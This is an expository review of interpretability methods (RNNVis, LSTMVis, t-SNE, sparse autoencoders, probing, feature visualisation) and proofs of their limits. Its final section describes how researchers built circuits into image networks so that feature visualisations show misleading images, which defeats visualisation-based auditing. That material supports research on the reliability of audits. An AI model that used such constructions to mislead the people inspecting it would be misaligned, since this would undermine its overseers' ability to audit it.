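Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from words rather than phrases. They had noticed that almost every word changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond to many words. Their program, RNNVis, has no search function for patterns like the one in LSTMVis. It calculates the average change that each word w causes in the hidden state,

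s(w) = mean of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) over all positions t where the word is w,

and then sorts words and units into groups at the same time, so that the words in one group mostly affect the units in a matching group. (For an LSTM, it uses the memory vector in place of h.) On the screen, groups of words appear as word clouds, with links to groups of units. For an LSTM with 200 units per layer, one cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained "would", "could" and "should".

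Recurrent networks are designed to use context, but averaging over all occurrences of a word removes its influence. RNNVis therefore has a second view that follows single sentences. Ming and colleagues used it on a GRU trained to tell positive restaurant reviews from negative ones. They compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in the opposite order. The units associated with negative words changed much more at "though" in the first sentence, where it introduces the complaint, than in the second.

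Their most practical discovery came from the same GRU. The word cloud for negative words included "never" and "not" but lacked "bad" and "worst". This made one of the researchers suspicious, and they found that the data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The word cloud prompted them to look for an imbalance that they could also have found just by counting the labels.

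LSTMVis similarly helped a genomics researcher who used it on his own network. He noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned layer.

Ming and colleagues also asked four specialists to explore the GRUs from before and after the correction and guess which performed better. All four were right, which is encouraging, but four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16.

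### Maps of thousands of inputs

The projections by Rauber and colleagues show a whole dataset at once. Unlike the handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers did not form clear groups before training. In an untrained network with fully connected layers, 21% of a point's nearest neighbours in the plot showed the same digit as that point, compared with 67% after training, so the groups of house numbers are mostly the result of training.

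In a convolutional network, which is better suited to images, the figure was 85%, and almost every digit formed two groups instead of one. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images behind the points and found light digits on dark backgrounds in one group and dark digits on light backgrounds in the other. Hundreds of publications had used these photographs, but Rauber and colleagues knew of none that reported this split. A diagnostic classifier for background brightness would probably have found the difference easily, but someone would have had to think of training one.

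They then tested this idea. If the networks were separating images by a difference unrelated to the digit, removing that difference should help. So they reduced each photograph to its edges, which look the same for light and dark digits, and trained the networks again. The fully connected network's accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points from 77.4%, and the convolutional network's by 0.65 points from 93.8%. The double groups also disappeared from the plots. The gain in accuracy is not conclusive by itself, since reducing a photograph to edges also removes its colours, but the two results together make a good case for the idea.

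Rauber and colleagues drew maps of units too, placing two units close together if their activations were strongly correlated, positively or negatively. The map of a network trained on handwritten digits showed no clear pattern until they coloured each unit by how useful it was for distinguishing the digit 8 from the others. The most useful units were next to each other, whereas in the untrained network they were scattered. The usefulness scores were calculated using the correct labels, so the map became readable only with the kind of information that a diagnostic classifier requires.

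They warn that t-SNE can produce misleading patterns, that an outlier may appear or not depending on the random starting positions, and that a plot without clear groups proves little. Their own results for small photographs of animals and vehicles illustrate the last point. In the plot of the last hidden layer, only 53% of a point's neighbours belonged to the same class, but the network's output layer, a linear classifier applied to the same hidden states, got 79% of the images right. These are different measures, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but anyone who judged by the overlap in the plot would underestimate how much a weighted sum can extract.

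### Features that nobody asked for

For current language models, the main tool for this kind of exploration is the sparse autoencoder. It usually produces far too many features for people to read through, so researchers get another language model to label them, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes. For each feature, they collect texts in which its value is high and texts in which it is low, and ask the model what the first set has in common. The answer, for example "Byzantine Empire", becomes the label. They can then test the label by asking a model which texts in a further sample contain the concept, and measuring how well its answers agree with the feature's values.

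Some labels are broad and others very specific. Labels for features from news headlines include "protests or actions of dissent" and "cats or cat-related topics", while one feature from speeches in Congress is labelled as criticism of Congress for failing to act. The Byzantine feature also responded to passages in French and Spanish.

Peng and colleagues wrote their paper after two large evaluations found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind made research on them a lower priority. They argue that all these failures concern *known concepts*, where the researcher names the concept at the outset. Examples are detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The successes concern *unknown concepts*, where the concept is the answer to the question, as in "What do headlines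 that attract readers have in common?" An unknown concept may be familiar to everyone, but the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand.

They give two reasons why the difference matters. The first is that a sparse autoencoder computes its features from the hidden state and reconstructs that state imperfectly, so it loses some information. Researchers who already know the concept can avoid this loss by training a classifier on the hidden state itself.

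The second reason is that mistakes do less harm in a search for ideas. Suppose a feature for surprise responds to only half of the surprising headlines. A detector based on it would miss the other half. But a researcher looking for hypotheses only needs the feature to suggest surprise as a possible factor. The researcher can then label every headline for surprise and check whether surprising headlines get more clicks, without using the autoencoder again.

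The positive evidence comes mainly from two studies. In the first, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts, such as headlines, and picked the features that best predicted an outcome such as readers' engagement. They used the labels of these features as hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from the same procedure without the autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful.

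In the second study, Lindsey and colleagues examined how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had selected the rhyme before writing the second line. The researchers followed up with interventions.

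The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, and it fits what people found with LSTMVis and t-SNE, where the most interesting results were also ones that nobody had been looking for. However, only the couplet study is about what a network represents, since the headline study uses a network's representations to learn about headlines. The headline study compared several ways of generating hypotheses, but Peng and colleagues mention no such comparison for the couplet study. The couplet study therefore shows that a sparse autoencoder can lead to a discovery, but not that it is better at this than other methods. Peng and colleagues also concede that sparse autoencoders may yet become competitive for known concepts, and that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has less reason to be persuaded.

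### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

In all these cases, someone looks at examples and says what they have in common. A simple way to test whether the person has understood a unit is to ask for a prediction about a new input. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of its units scans the whole image for some pattern, and the researchers averaged the unit's activation over all positions.

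Participants saw reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and images that activate it very little on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and participants had to choose the one that activates the unit strongly. They also rated their confidence, and found out after each trial whether they were right. One condition used synthetic reference images from feature visualisation, another used ordinary photographs from a large collection, and a third had no reference images.

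In their first experiment, with ten participants, Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a simple baseline for feature visualisation to beat. Participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, give or take a few points, and close to the 50% expected by chance without any reference images. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess at random, they knew it in 64% of the trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

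The second experiment had 23 participants, some of whom had experience with such networks or with feature visualisation. These experts were not significantly better than the lay people, contrary to what the researchers expected. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, which is how publications often present feature visualisations, accuracy fell to 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. On the same assumption about guessing, people knew the answer in only 30% and 46% of these trials, respectively.

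Publications also tend to show the units whose images are easiest to interpret. Borowski and colleagues compared units hand-picked for this reason with randomly chosen ones. Participants were only slightly more accurate on the hand-picked units, and the difference was not statistically significant. This partly answers the worry that published examples are unrepresentative, although with ten participants a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

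These accuracies are close to the best one can hope for, because the test always paired a new photograph from among those that activate the unit most with one from among those that activate it least. Two photographs with more similar activations would presumably be much harder to tell apart. The comparison also somewhat favours photographs, because participants could match them by the objects they show, whereas synthetic images look like nothing in the collection. But this advantage is also useful in practice, since people usually want to understand how a network handles real images.

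Advocates of feature visualisation could reply that it is meant to show what causes a unit to respond. A photograph of a dog contains a head, fur and grass, any of which might activate the unit, while a synthetic image is supposed to contain only what matters. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of an image, such as the dog's head, and asking people how the unit's activation would change. In a large online experiment and in tests with experts, accuracy was 68% with synthetic images and 60% with no example images. Synthetic images therefore helped people a little, but other kinds of examples helped about as much, and Zimmermann found no evidence that feature visualisation explains a unit's responses better than these simpler alternatives.

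### One unit, several meanings

The readers in these experiments at least received new images from the same kind of collection as the examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports problems that arose when the researchers changed the collection. BERT is a language model with 768 units per layer. The researchers took the last layer's hidden state at a special position that stands for the whole sentence, chose a unit, and listed the ten sentences that activated it most.

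The sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly, out of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton, so it looked like a unit for song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each list suggests a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations are unrelated.

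To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from these three datasets and a second Wikipedia sample. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some sets came from random units and others from random *directions*, meaning weighted sums of all the units with random weights.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
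| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The last row shows that the patterns the annotators saw in the top sentences were real. But they found patterns just as often for random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own. Finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four datasets.

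Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. Similarly, the ten northernmost households in a city probably live in the same area and may have similar incomes, but latitude doesn't represent income. The ten northernmost households in another city may have quite different things in common. The four datasets are like different cities because they occupy separate regions of BERT's hidden states. The researchers showed this separation with a two-dimensional projection and with a linear classifier that could identify a sentence's dataset from its hidden state.

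Some units do have a meaning that carries over between datasets, although most of what one sees in a single dataset does not carry over. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words become steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increases. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word they examined. It was true of 7.4% in both the novels and the first set of Wikipedia sentences, including 5.9% where the trend went in the same direction. If the two datasets had nothing in common, one would expect only about 3% to show a trend in the same direction in both.

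The same problem can affect the labels given to sparse autoencoder features, which also start from the texts where a feature has its highest values. Scoring a label on further texts guards well against careless descriptions. But if those texts come from the same source as the first ones, a label that holds only for that source will still score well. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

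### From one example to a general claim

Even on a single dataset, ten top sentences out of 198,085 are 0.005% of the data. They don't show which inputs activate the unit at, for example, 70% of its maximum, which Borowski and colleagues mention as a common objection to feature visualisation. A unit may respond most strongly to one thing and somewhat less strongly to several others, and a description based on its top sentences would then be correct but incomplete.

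A collection of good examples can't show how many units have a clear meaning. Karpathy and colleagues show about a dozen cells at most and don't say how many they looked at. Strobelt and colleagues, who explored many networks with their tool, rarely found single units with a clear meaning in text or biological data, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. But they found several in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit stayed on through an entire standard chord progression. The share of such units seems to depend heavily on the data, and estimating it would require a random sample of units and a fixed rule for what counts as clear.

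The coloured text shows that the quote cell was on throughout one long quotation. To find out whether it is on in every quotation and off everywhere else, someone would have to check the rest of the novel. A short program could do this by marking where each quotation begins and ends and comparing the marks with the cell's values. These marks are the labels that a diagnostic classifier needs, and researchers could also use them to check whether other cells carry the same information.

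## What can be proved about the limits of each method

When people misinterpret a unit or a classifier fails to detect a property, a more careful reader or a better classifier might have succeeded. Proofs can show when no such improvement would help. Such proofs exist for feature visualisation, two-dimensional plots and diagnostic classifiers.

### Two extremes don't determine a unit

Feature visualisation searches for the input that makes a unit most active. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what anyone could infer from a perfect version of it. This version always finds the inputs that make the unit most and least active, and gives the unit's activation at each. A *decoder* is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses these two inputs and two activations to predict the unit's activation on every other input. Its error is the largest mistake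 it makes on any input.

One simple decoder always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, so it is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error if one knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every unit and every decoder, there is a unit with the same two extremes on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range. The same limit holds even if one knows that the unit's function consists of straight pieces (*piecewise affine*), or that it only ever rises or only ever falls as the inputs grow (*monotonic*).

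A case with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows why. Take two functions:

early(x) = min(1, 10x)

late(x) = max(0, 10x − 9)

One function rises from 0 to 1 before x reaches 0.1 and then stays at 1. Another stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises to 1. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a search for the extremes can return the same answer for both. A decoder given only that answer has to make the same prediction for both functions at x = 0.5, where the first is 1 and the second is 0. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by half the range for each function, and any other prediction is worse for one of them.

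A similar bound holds when each function has only one minimum and one maximum. The late function has its minimum at every point up to 0.9, so the search could have returned a more informative one. Replacing each function f with 0.99f + 0.01x removes these ties. Both functions then increase over the whole interval, with a single minimum at 0 and a single maximum at 1. At x = 0.5 their values are 0.995 and 0.005, so the decoder must still be wrong by at least 0.495 on one of them.

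These functions are simple enough that a network can compute either with one or two units of the common type that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original pair differ by the full range on 80% of all inputs. Knowing that the network was trained successfully doesn't help either, because Geirhos and colleagues show that each function is the best possible solution for some training set.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a similar result for an easier question, whether a unit's activation on a new input is closer to its maximum or its minimum. No decoder can guarantee the right answer from visualisations. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw synthetic images still picked the more activating of two photographs in 82% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the proof. People's assumptions may suit the units of a particular network but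 fail for other units with the same visualisations, and nobody can tell from the visualisations which kind of unit they are looking at. The 82% had to be found by experiment, and it is evidence about the units of Inception V1, at least for photographs with extreme activations.

Knowing more about the unit can help. If its function is convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points), the proven minimum error drops from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. In the example, a limit of 2 still allows an error of half the range, whereas a limit of 1 means the function must be a straight line. The extremes determine a function if it is constant or if it is a straight line in one variable. With two variables, they may not determine even a flat plane. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at the point (0, 1) and 1 at (1,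 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Units deep inside an image network respond to many thousands of pixel values, and nobody can assume that their functions are as simple as a plane.

The theorem's argument also extends to lists of the real inputs that most activate a unit because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and differ greatly nearby. It doesn't apply to a plot of the unit's activations on many ordinary inputs. A single activation measured at x = 0.5 would have distinguished the early function from the late one. A random sample doesn't determine the activation on an input outside it, but it shows how the unit usually behaves on inputs of that kind.

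The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often training produces units as misleading as the two functions above. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, because answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on realistic data.

### What a flat picture keeps

A scatter plot shows hidden states for hundreds or thousands of inputs, so it isn't limited to extremes. It loses information because it reduces many dimensions to two, and the loss depends on the projection method.

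A two-dimensional PCA plot of Elman's 70-unit network shows two components, each a weighted sum of the units, and leaves out the other 68. Hidden states that differ only in the missing components appear at the same point, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be linearly separable in the full space. But if a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a linear classifier can also separate them in the full space, because a weighted sum of the two components is also a weighted sum of the units.

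t-SNE discards something else, namely the actual distances. For each pair of hidden states i and j, it turns the distance dᵢⱼ into a weight that expresses how strongly j counts as a neighbour of i:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all the other points k. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the plane so that similar weights, computed from distances on the plane, match the original weights as closely as possible.

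Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, derive much of their argument from one property of this formula. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels out, so the weights and the plot stay the same.

t-SNE can draw the same picture for two datasets even when the groups are much more distinct in one than in the other. Suppose the first dataset has two groups of hidden states, with a distance of 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 991 to each gives the second dataset, with squared distances of 992 and 1,000 and distances of about 31.5 and 31.6. Members of different groups are now only 0.4% further apart than members of the same group.

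Bergam and colleagues measure how distinct groups are with the *silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. In the example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any grouped dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score multiplied by that factor. They constructed such a dataset for genetic measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original plot.

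Adding a constant to every squared distance amounts to moving each point in its own direction, and independent noise spread over many units has roughly this effect. Bergam and colleagues concede that ignoring such noise can be useful. The impostor also keeps the order of the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. A clear cluster in a t-SNE plot may therefore correctly show which hidden states are closer together, but the width of the gap doesn't show how much closer they are. Bergam and colleagues also prove that every plot t-SNE can produce can come from a dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of the same value. When distances are almost equal, even their order may be an accident of the sample.

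t-SNE can also hide clusters that do exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one more point at the centre of them all. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. With this many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it becomes their nearest neighbour. The same thing happened with sentence vectors that a language model had produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score of the topics in the plot. An ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain such points unless someone puts them there.

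A more common problem is that t-SNE can hide outliers. In a t-SNE plot of many points, the gap between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point was in the original data (the proof requires that diameter to be at least 1). In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a financial dataset with 50 frauds among 5,050 cases, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other cases, while PCA kept most of them apart. A researcher who uses t-SNE to look for inputs that a network treats unusually could easily miss them.

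Earlier proofs were more encouraging. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, objected that the proof only shows that each cluster contracts, so all the clusters could still collapse into one another. They then proved that the clusters do stay apart under suitable conditions. But these proofs start from strong clusters in the hidden states and conclude that the plot will have clear ones. People who look at plots reason in the opposite direction, from the plot to the hidden states, and the results of Bergam and colleagues apply to that inference. So the clear groups of house numbers that Rauber and colleagues found after training don't measure how far apart the digits were in the network.

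Drawing the plot another way would not remove the problem altogether. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) consider every possible pattern of neighbours among n points. For nearly all of these patterns, keeping neighbours close and other points further away takes a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of n. If the plot must use ordinary straight-line distances and allow no overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours, the number grows in proportion to n. However, a typical pattern links each point to about half of the others at random, and neighbourhoods among hidden states are much more orderly. The proof therefore rules out a method that works for every dataset, though some datasets do fit on a plane.

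### An unrestricted classifier measures the input

A diagnostic classifier can use all the units at once, so it avoids these losses. The difficulty with classifiers is what their scores mean. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the idea that researchers want to know how much information a hidden state R contains about a property T, such as a word's part of speech. In information theory, this is

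I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But the expected cross-entropy of a classifier on new data is never lower, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a minimum for the information. A more accurate classifier gives a higher minimum, closer to the truth. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best classifier they can train, however complex it is. This contradicts the usual advice to keep the classifier simple.

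They then turn the argument against the whole method. Alain and Bengio had already pointed out that hidden states can't contain more information about the property than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that they don't contain less either, provided that no two sentences produce identical hidden states, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. A perfect classifier would therefore get the same score from the hidden states as from the raw text. That score depends on how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language, not about the network. Even a network with random weights would get the same score if it kept all sentences distinct.

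The assumption could hold for the sums of nine numbers that Hupkes and colleagues gave to their GRU. There are 21⁹ choices for the numbers, 2⁸ for the operators and 1,430 for the brackets, which makes about 58 bits per sum. The GRU's fifteen units, stored as 32-bit numbers, can hold 480 bits. The final hidden state could therefore contain the entire sum, in which case an unlimited classifier could work out any intermediate result, cumulative or recursive, and the difference between the correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 would disappear. The comparison between the two strategies was informative only because the decoding models were linear.

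A hidden state with room for information about the input does not necessarily hold that information. Pimentel and colleagues leave aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers, and a network may give two different inputs the same hidden state. Their experiments also show how far real classifiers are from perfect ones. They trained deep classifiers to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 for each setting, and compared hidden states from BERT with vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

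| Uncertainty about the part of speech, in bits | English | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beforehand | 3.61 | 3.03 |
| After seeing BERT's hidden state | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| After seeing the fastText vector | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT provided more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In English it provided 0.16 bits more, but in Turkish it provided less, which should be impossible on their assumptions. If one can recover the word from BERT's hidden state, one can also look up its fastText vector, so the hidden state must contain at least as much information as the vector. They attribute the discrepancy to limited training data. Although they made the classifiers as powerful as they could, the scores still depended on how easily the classifiers could learn to extract the information. They recommend that future work define this *ease of extraction*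 precisely.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that suits this purpose. One first chooses a class V of permitted classifiers. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach with the hidden state, and H_V(T) the lowest that it can reach without it. The *usable information* is the difference:

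I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is the same quantity that Pimentel and colleagues measure. If V contains only linear classifiers, the quantity is the part of the information that a weighted sum can extract, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the extreme case of encryption as an illustration. A reader without the key cannot use the information in an encrypted message, but decrypting the message makes that information usable again.

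Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create information in the ordinary sense. In the toy example with the units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, the hidden state contains one bit about whether a differs from b, if both answers are equally frequent, but a linear classifier can use none of it. If the next layer computes the absolute value of h₂, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they agree, a linear classifier on that layer can be perfect. The usable information has then risen from zero to one bit, while the total has stayed at one bit.

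This answers the objection that a classifier only measures the input, because usable information can differ between layers and between a trained and an untrained network. But every result depends on V, and no choice of V is neutral. Linear classifiers are a reasonable choice, since layers generally begin by taking weighted sums of the units before them. The rest of the network has many layers, though, and can extract things that a single weighted sum can't. Comparing two hidden states using the same V is therefore safer than reading a single score as the amount of information available to the network.

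Xu and colleagues also prove that restricting the class makes it possible to estimate usable information reliably from limited data. For linear classifiers, an older theorem shows roughly how much data this takes.

### How many labellings a linear classifier can fit

Suppose a researcher has N hidden states from a layer with d units and labels each one "yes" or "no". There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a linear classifier can reproduce without a mistake:

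C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

The formula applies to points in *general position*, which in the plane means that no three of them lie on a line. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same expression as an upper limit for any set of points, so other arrangements can't exceed it.

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the labelling in the toy example that no line can separate and the same labelling with "yes" and "no" swapped.

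The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines. Take a labelling that some line separates, and add a new point. Perhaps one can move the line until it passes exactly through the new point, without crossing any of the old ones. A tiny further push in either direction then gives the new point either label, so one old labelling becomes two. If the line can't reach the new point, the point's label is fixed. The labellings that double are those that a line through the new point can separate, and there are as many of them as in one dimension fewer. Hence

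C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Three points in the plane allow all 8 labellings, and three points on a line allow 6. Adding these again gives 14 for four points in the plane.

When N = 2(d + 1), the sum in Cover's formula covers half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all labellings. The table gives this value of N for a scatter plot, for the GRU of Hupkes and colleagues and for a layer with 4,096 units.

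| Dimensions | Every labelling fits up to | Half of all labellings fit at | About 1% fit at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| 15 | 16 points | 32 points | 48 points |
| 4,096 | 4,097 points | 8,194 points | 8,400 points |

*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the share of labellings a linear classifier can fit drops from nearly all to nearly none more abruptly as the number of dimensions grows, and in the limit it drops in a single step. With 4,096 units, a linear classifier can still fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points.

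A researcher with 5,000 labelled sentences and 4,096 units can therefore expect a perfect fit even if the labels come from coin tosses. Accuracy on the training examples is no evidence here, so the classifier must be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. With random labels, it will get about 50% of these right, however well it fitted the others. With 400 test examples, this figure typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, so an accuracy of 60% would be hard to explain as luck. Testing on new sentences is not enough if they are made of familiar words, because a classifier that has memorised a label for each word can still do well on them. Control tasks address this problem.

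Cover's argument also gives a rough idea of how many training examples are enough. If a line that separates the training examples can pass through a new point, those examples don't determine the point's label, because classifiers that fit them all perfectly can still disagree about it. This happens for a share C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d) of the labellings that a linear classifier can fit. At N = 2(d + 1), this share is 72% for 15 units and 98% for 4,096. With ten examples per unit, it falls to about 11% in both cases, but 4,096 units then require about 41,000 labelled examples.

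Finding a real property often takes fewer points. The calculation counts all separable labellings equally, including very contrived ones, whereas a property that a network encodes strongly in one direction is easy to find. Hidden states may also occupy only part of the available space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theory to such data and shows that the capacity of a linear classifier then depends on the number of dimensions the data span, not the number of units. If the hidden states of a layer with 4,096 units all lay in a subspace of 100 dimensions, a linear classifier could fit half of the labellings at 202 points instead of 8,194. Real hidden states are unlikely to lie exactly in a subspace, and a classifier with very large weights could exploit their small deviations from it. Researchers can discourage this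 by penalising large weights during fitting.

The same theorem gives plots an advantage. A scatter plot might show 100 hidden states, half of them red and half blue, with a straight line between the colours. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to colour 100 points, a line can separate at most 9,902, fewer than one in 10²⁶. Even someone who tried all 2,415 pairs of components of Elman's network would practically never see such a split by accident. This also holds for t-SNE, which places the points without using the labels. The split would be strong evidence that the hidden states are related to the property, even without held-out examples, although the size of the gap might mean nothing. If a linear classifier with 4,096 weights split the same 100 hidden states perfectly, that would be no evidence until the researcher had tested it on new ones. The calculation for plots holds only if the researcher chose the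 property before looking at the plot, because someone who sees two groups and then searches for a property that fits them has many more chances to find a match.

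## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain what most hidden states represent, so researchers usually can't check whether a visualisation or a diagnostic classifier is right. They can create cases where the answer is known by building a unit whose behaviour they have chosen, giving a classifier labels that the network can't have learned, or training a network on data in which some property is of no use. Visualisation and diagnostic classifiers have both failed such tests, in different ways.

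### A feather unit with a picture of a donut

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's two extremes don't determine its other activations. They also built misleading units into working networks. They started with Inception V1, in which each unit of the last layer stands for one class of photographs, including feathers (unit F) and donuts (unit D). They wanted to add a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a donut.

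The circuit needs three more units. Unit E is a small classifier that looks at the whole image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Units B and C then let through either D or F. With a very large constant k, the circuit computes

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, which makes B zero and C equal to F, so A responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, E is 0, which makes C zero and B equal to D, so A responds to donuts. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because feature visualisation starts from random noise and even the finished images don't look like photographs. When tested on new images, E classified 99.49% of them correctly. During the search for a strongly activating image, E stays at 0, so the program can raise A only by raising D, and it produces an image of a donut.

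Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualisation was that of the unit 100 places further along. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They attribute the loss to E's occasional mistakes. With a slightly different circuit, they made the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*.

Their other construction needs no classifier. It relies on feature visualisation driving units to much higher activations than photographs do. They added a *silent unit* to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image network. The silent unit's filter combines the original unit's pattern with a heavily weighted unrelated one, and its threshold is so high that no photograph activates it. The search for a visualisation passes that threshold, and the unrelated pattern then dominates. All 512 visualisations looked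 nearly the same, and the accuracy on photographs didn't change.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that few people may ever have a reason to do this. They consider, for example, a company that wants to hide something from a regulator, and conclude that feature visualisation is not reliable for auditing a network that someone else has trained. An auditor could easily catch the deception in the six-unit circuit by checking the photographs that activate A most, which would show feathers and not the donut. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always looking at real examples as well, but point out that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

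### Visualisations in unmodified networks

The manipulated networks don't show how visualisations behave in ordinary ones, so Geirhos and colleagues returned to the last layer of an unmodified Inception V1, where training has fixed what each unit should respond to. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

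They measured this with a rank correlation s, which is high if two images put the units of a layer in a similar order of activation. They rescaled it so that

score = (s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other).

Here s_vis is the similarity between a class's visualisation and photographs of that class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_other is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A perfect visualisation would score about 1. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a cat was no more similar to the cat visualisation than to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. It rose only in the last third.

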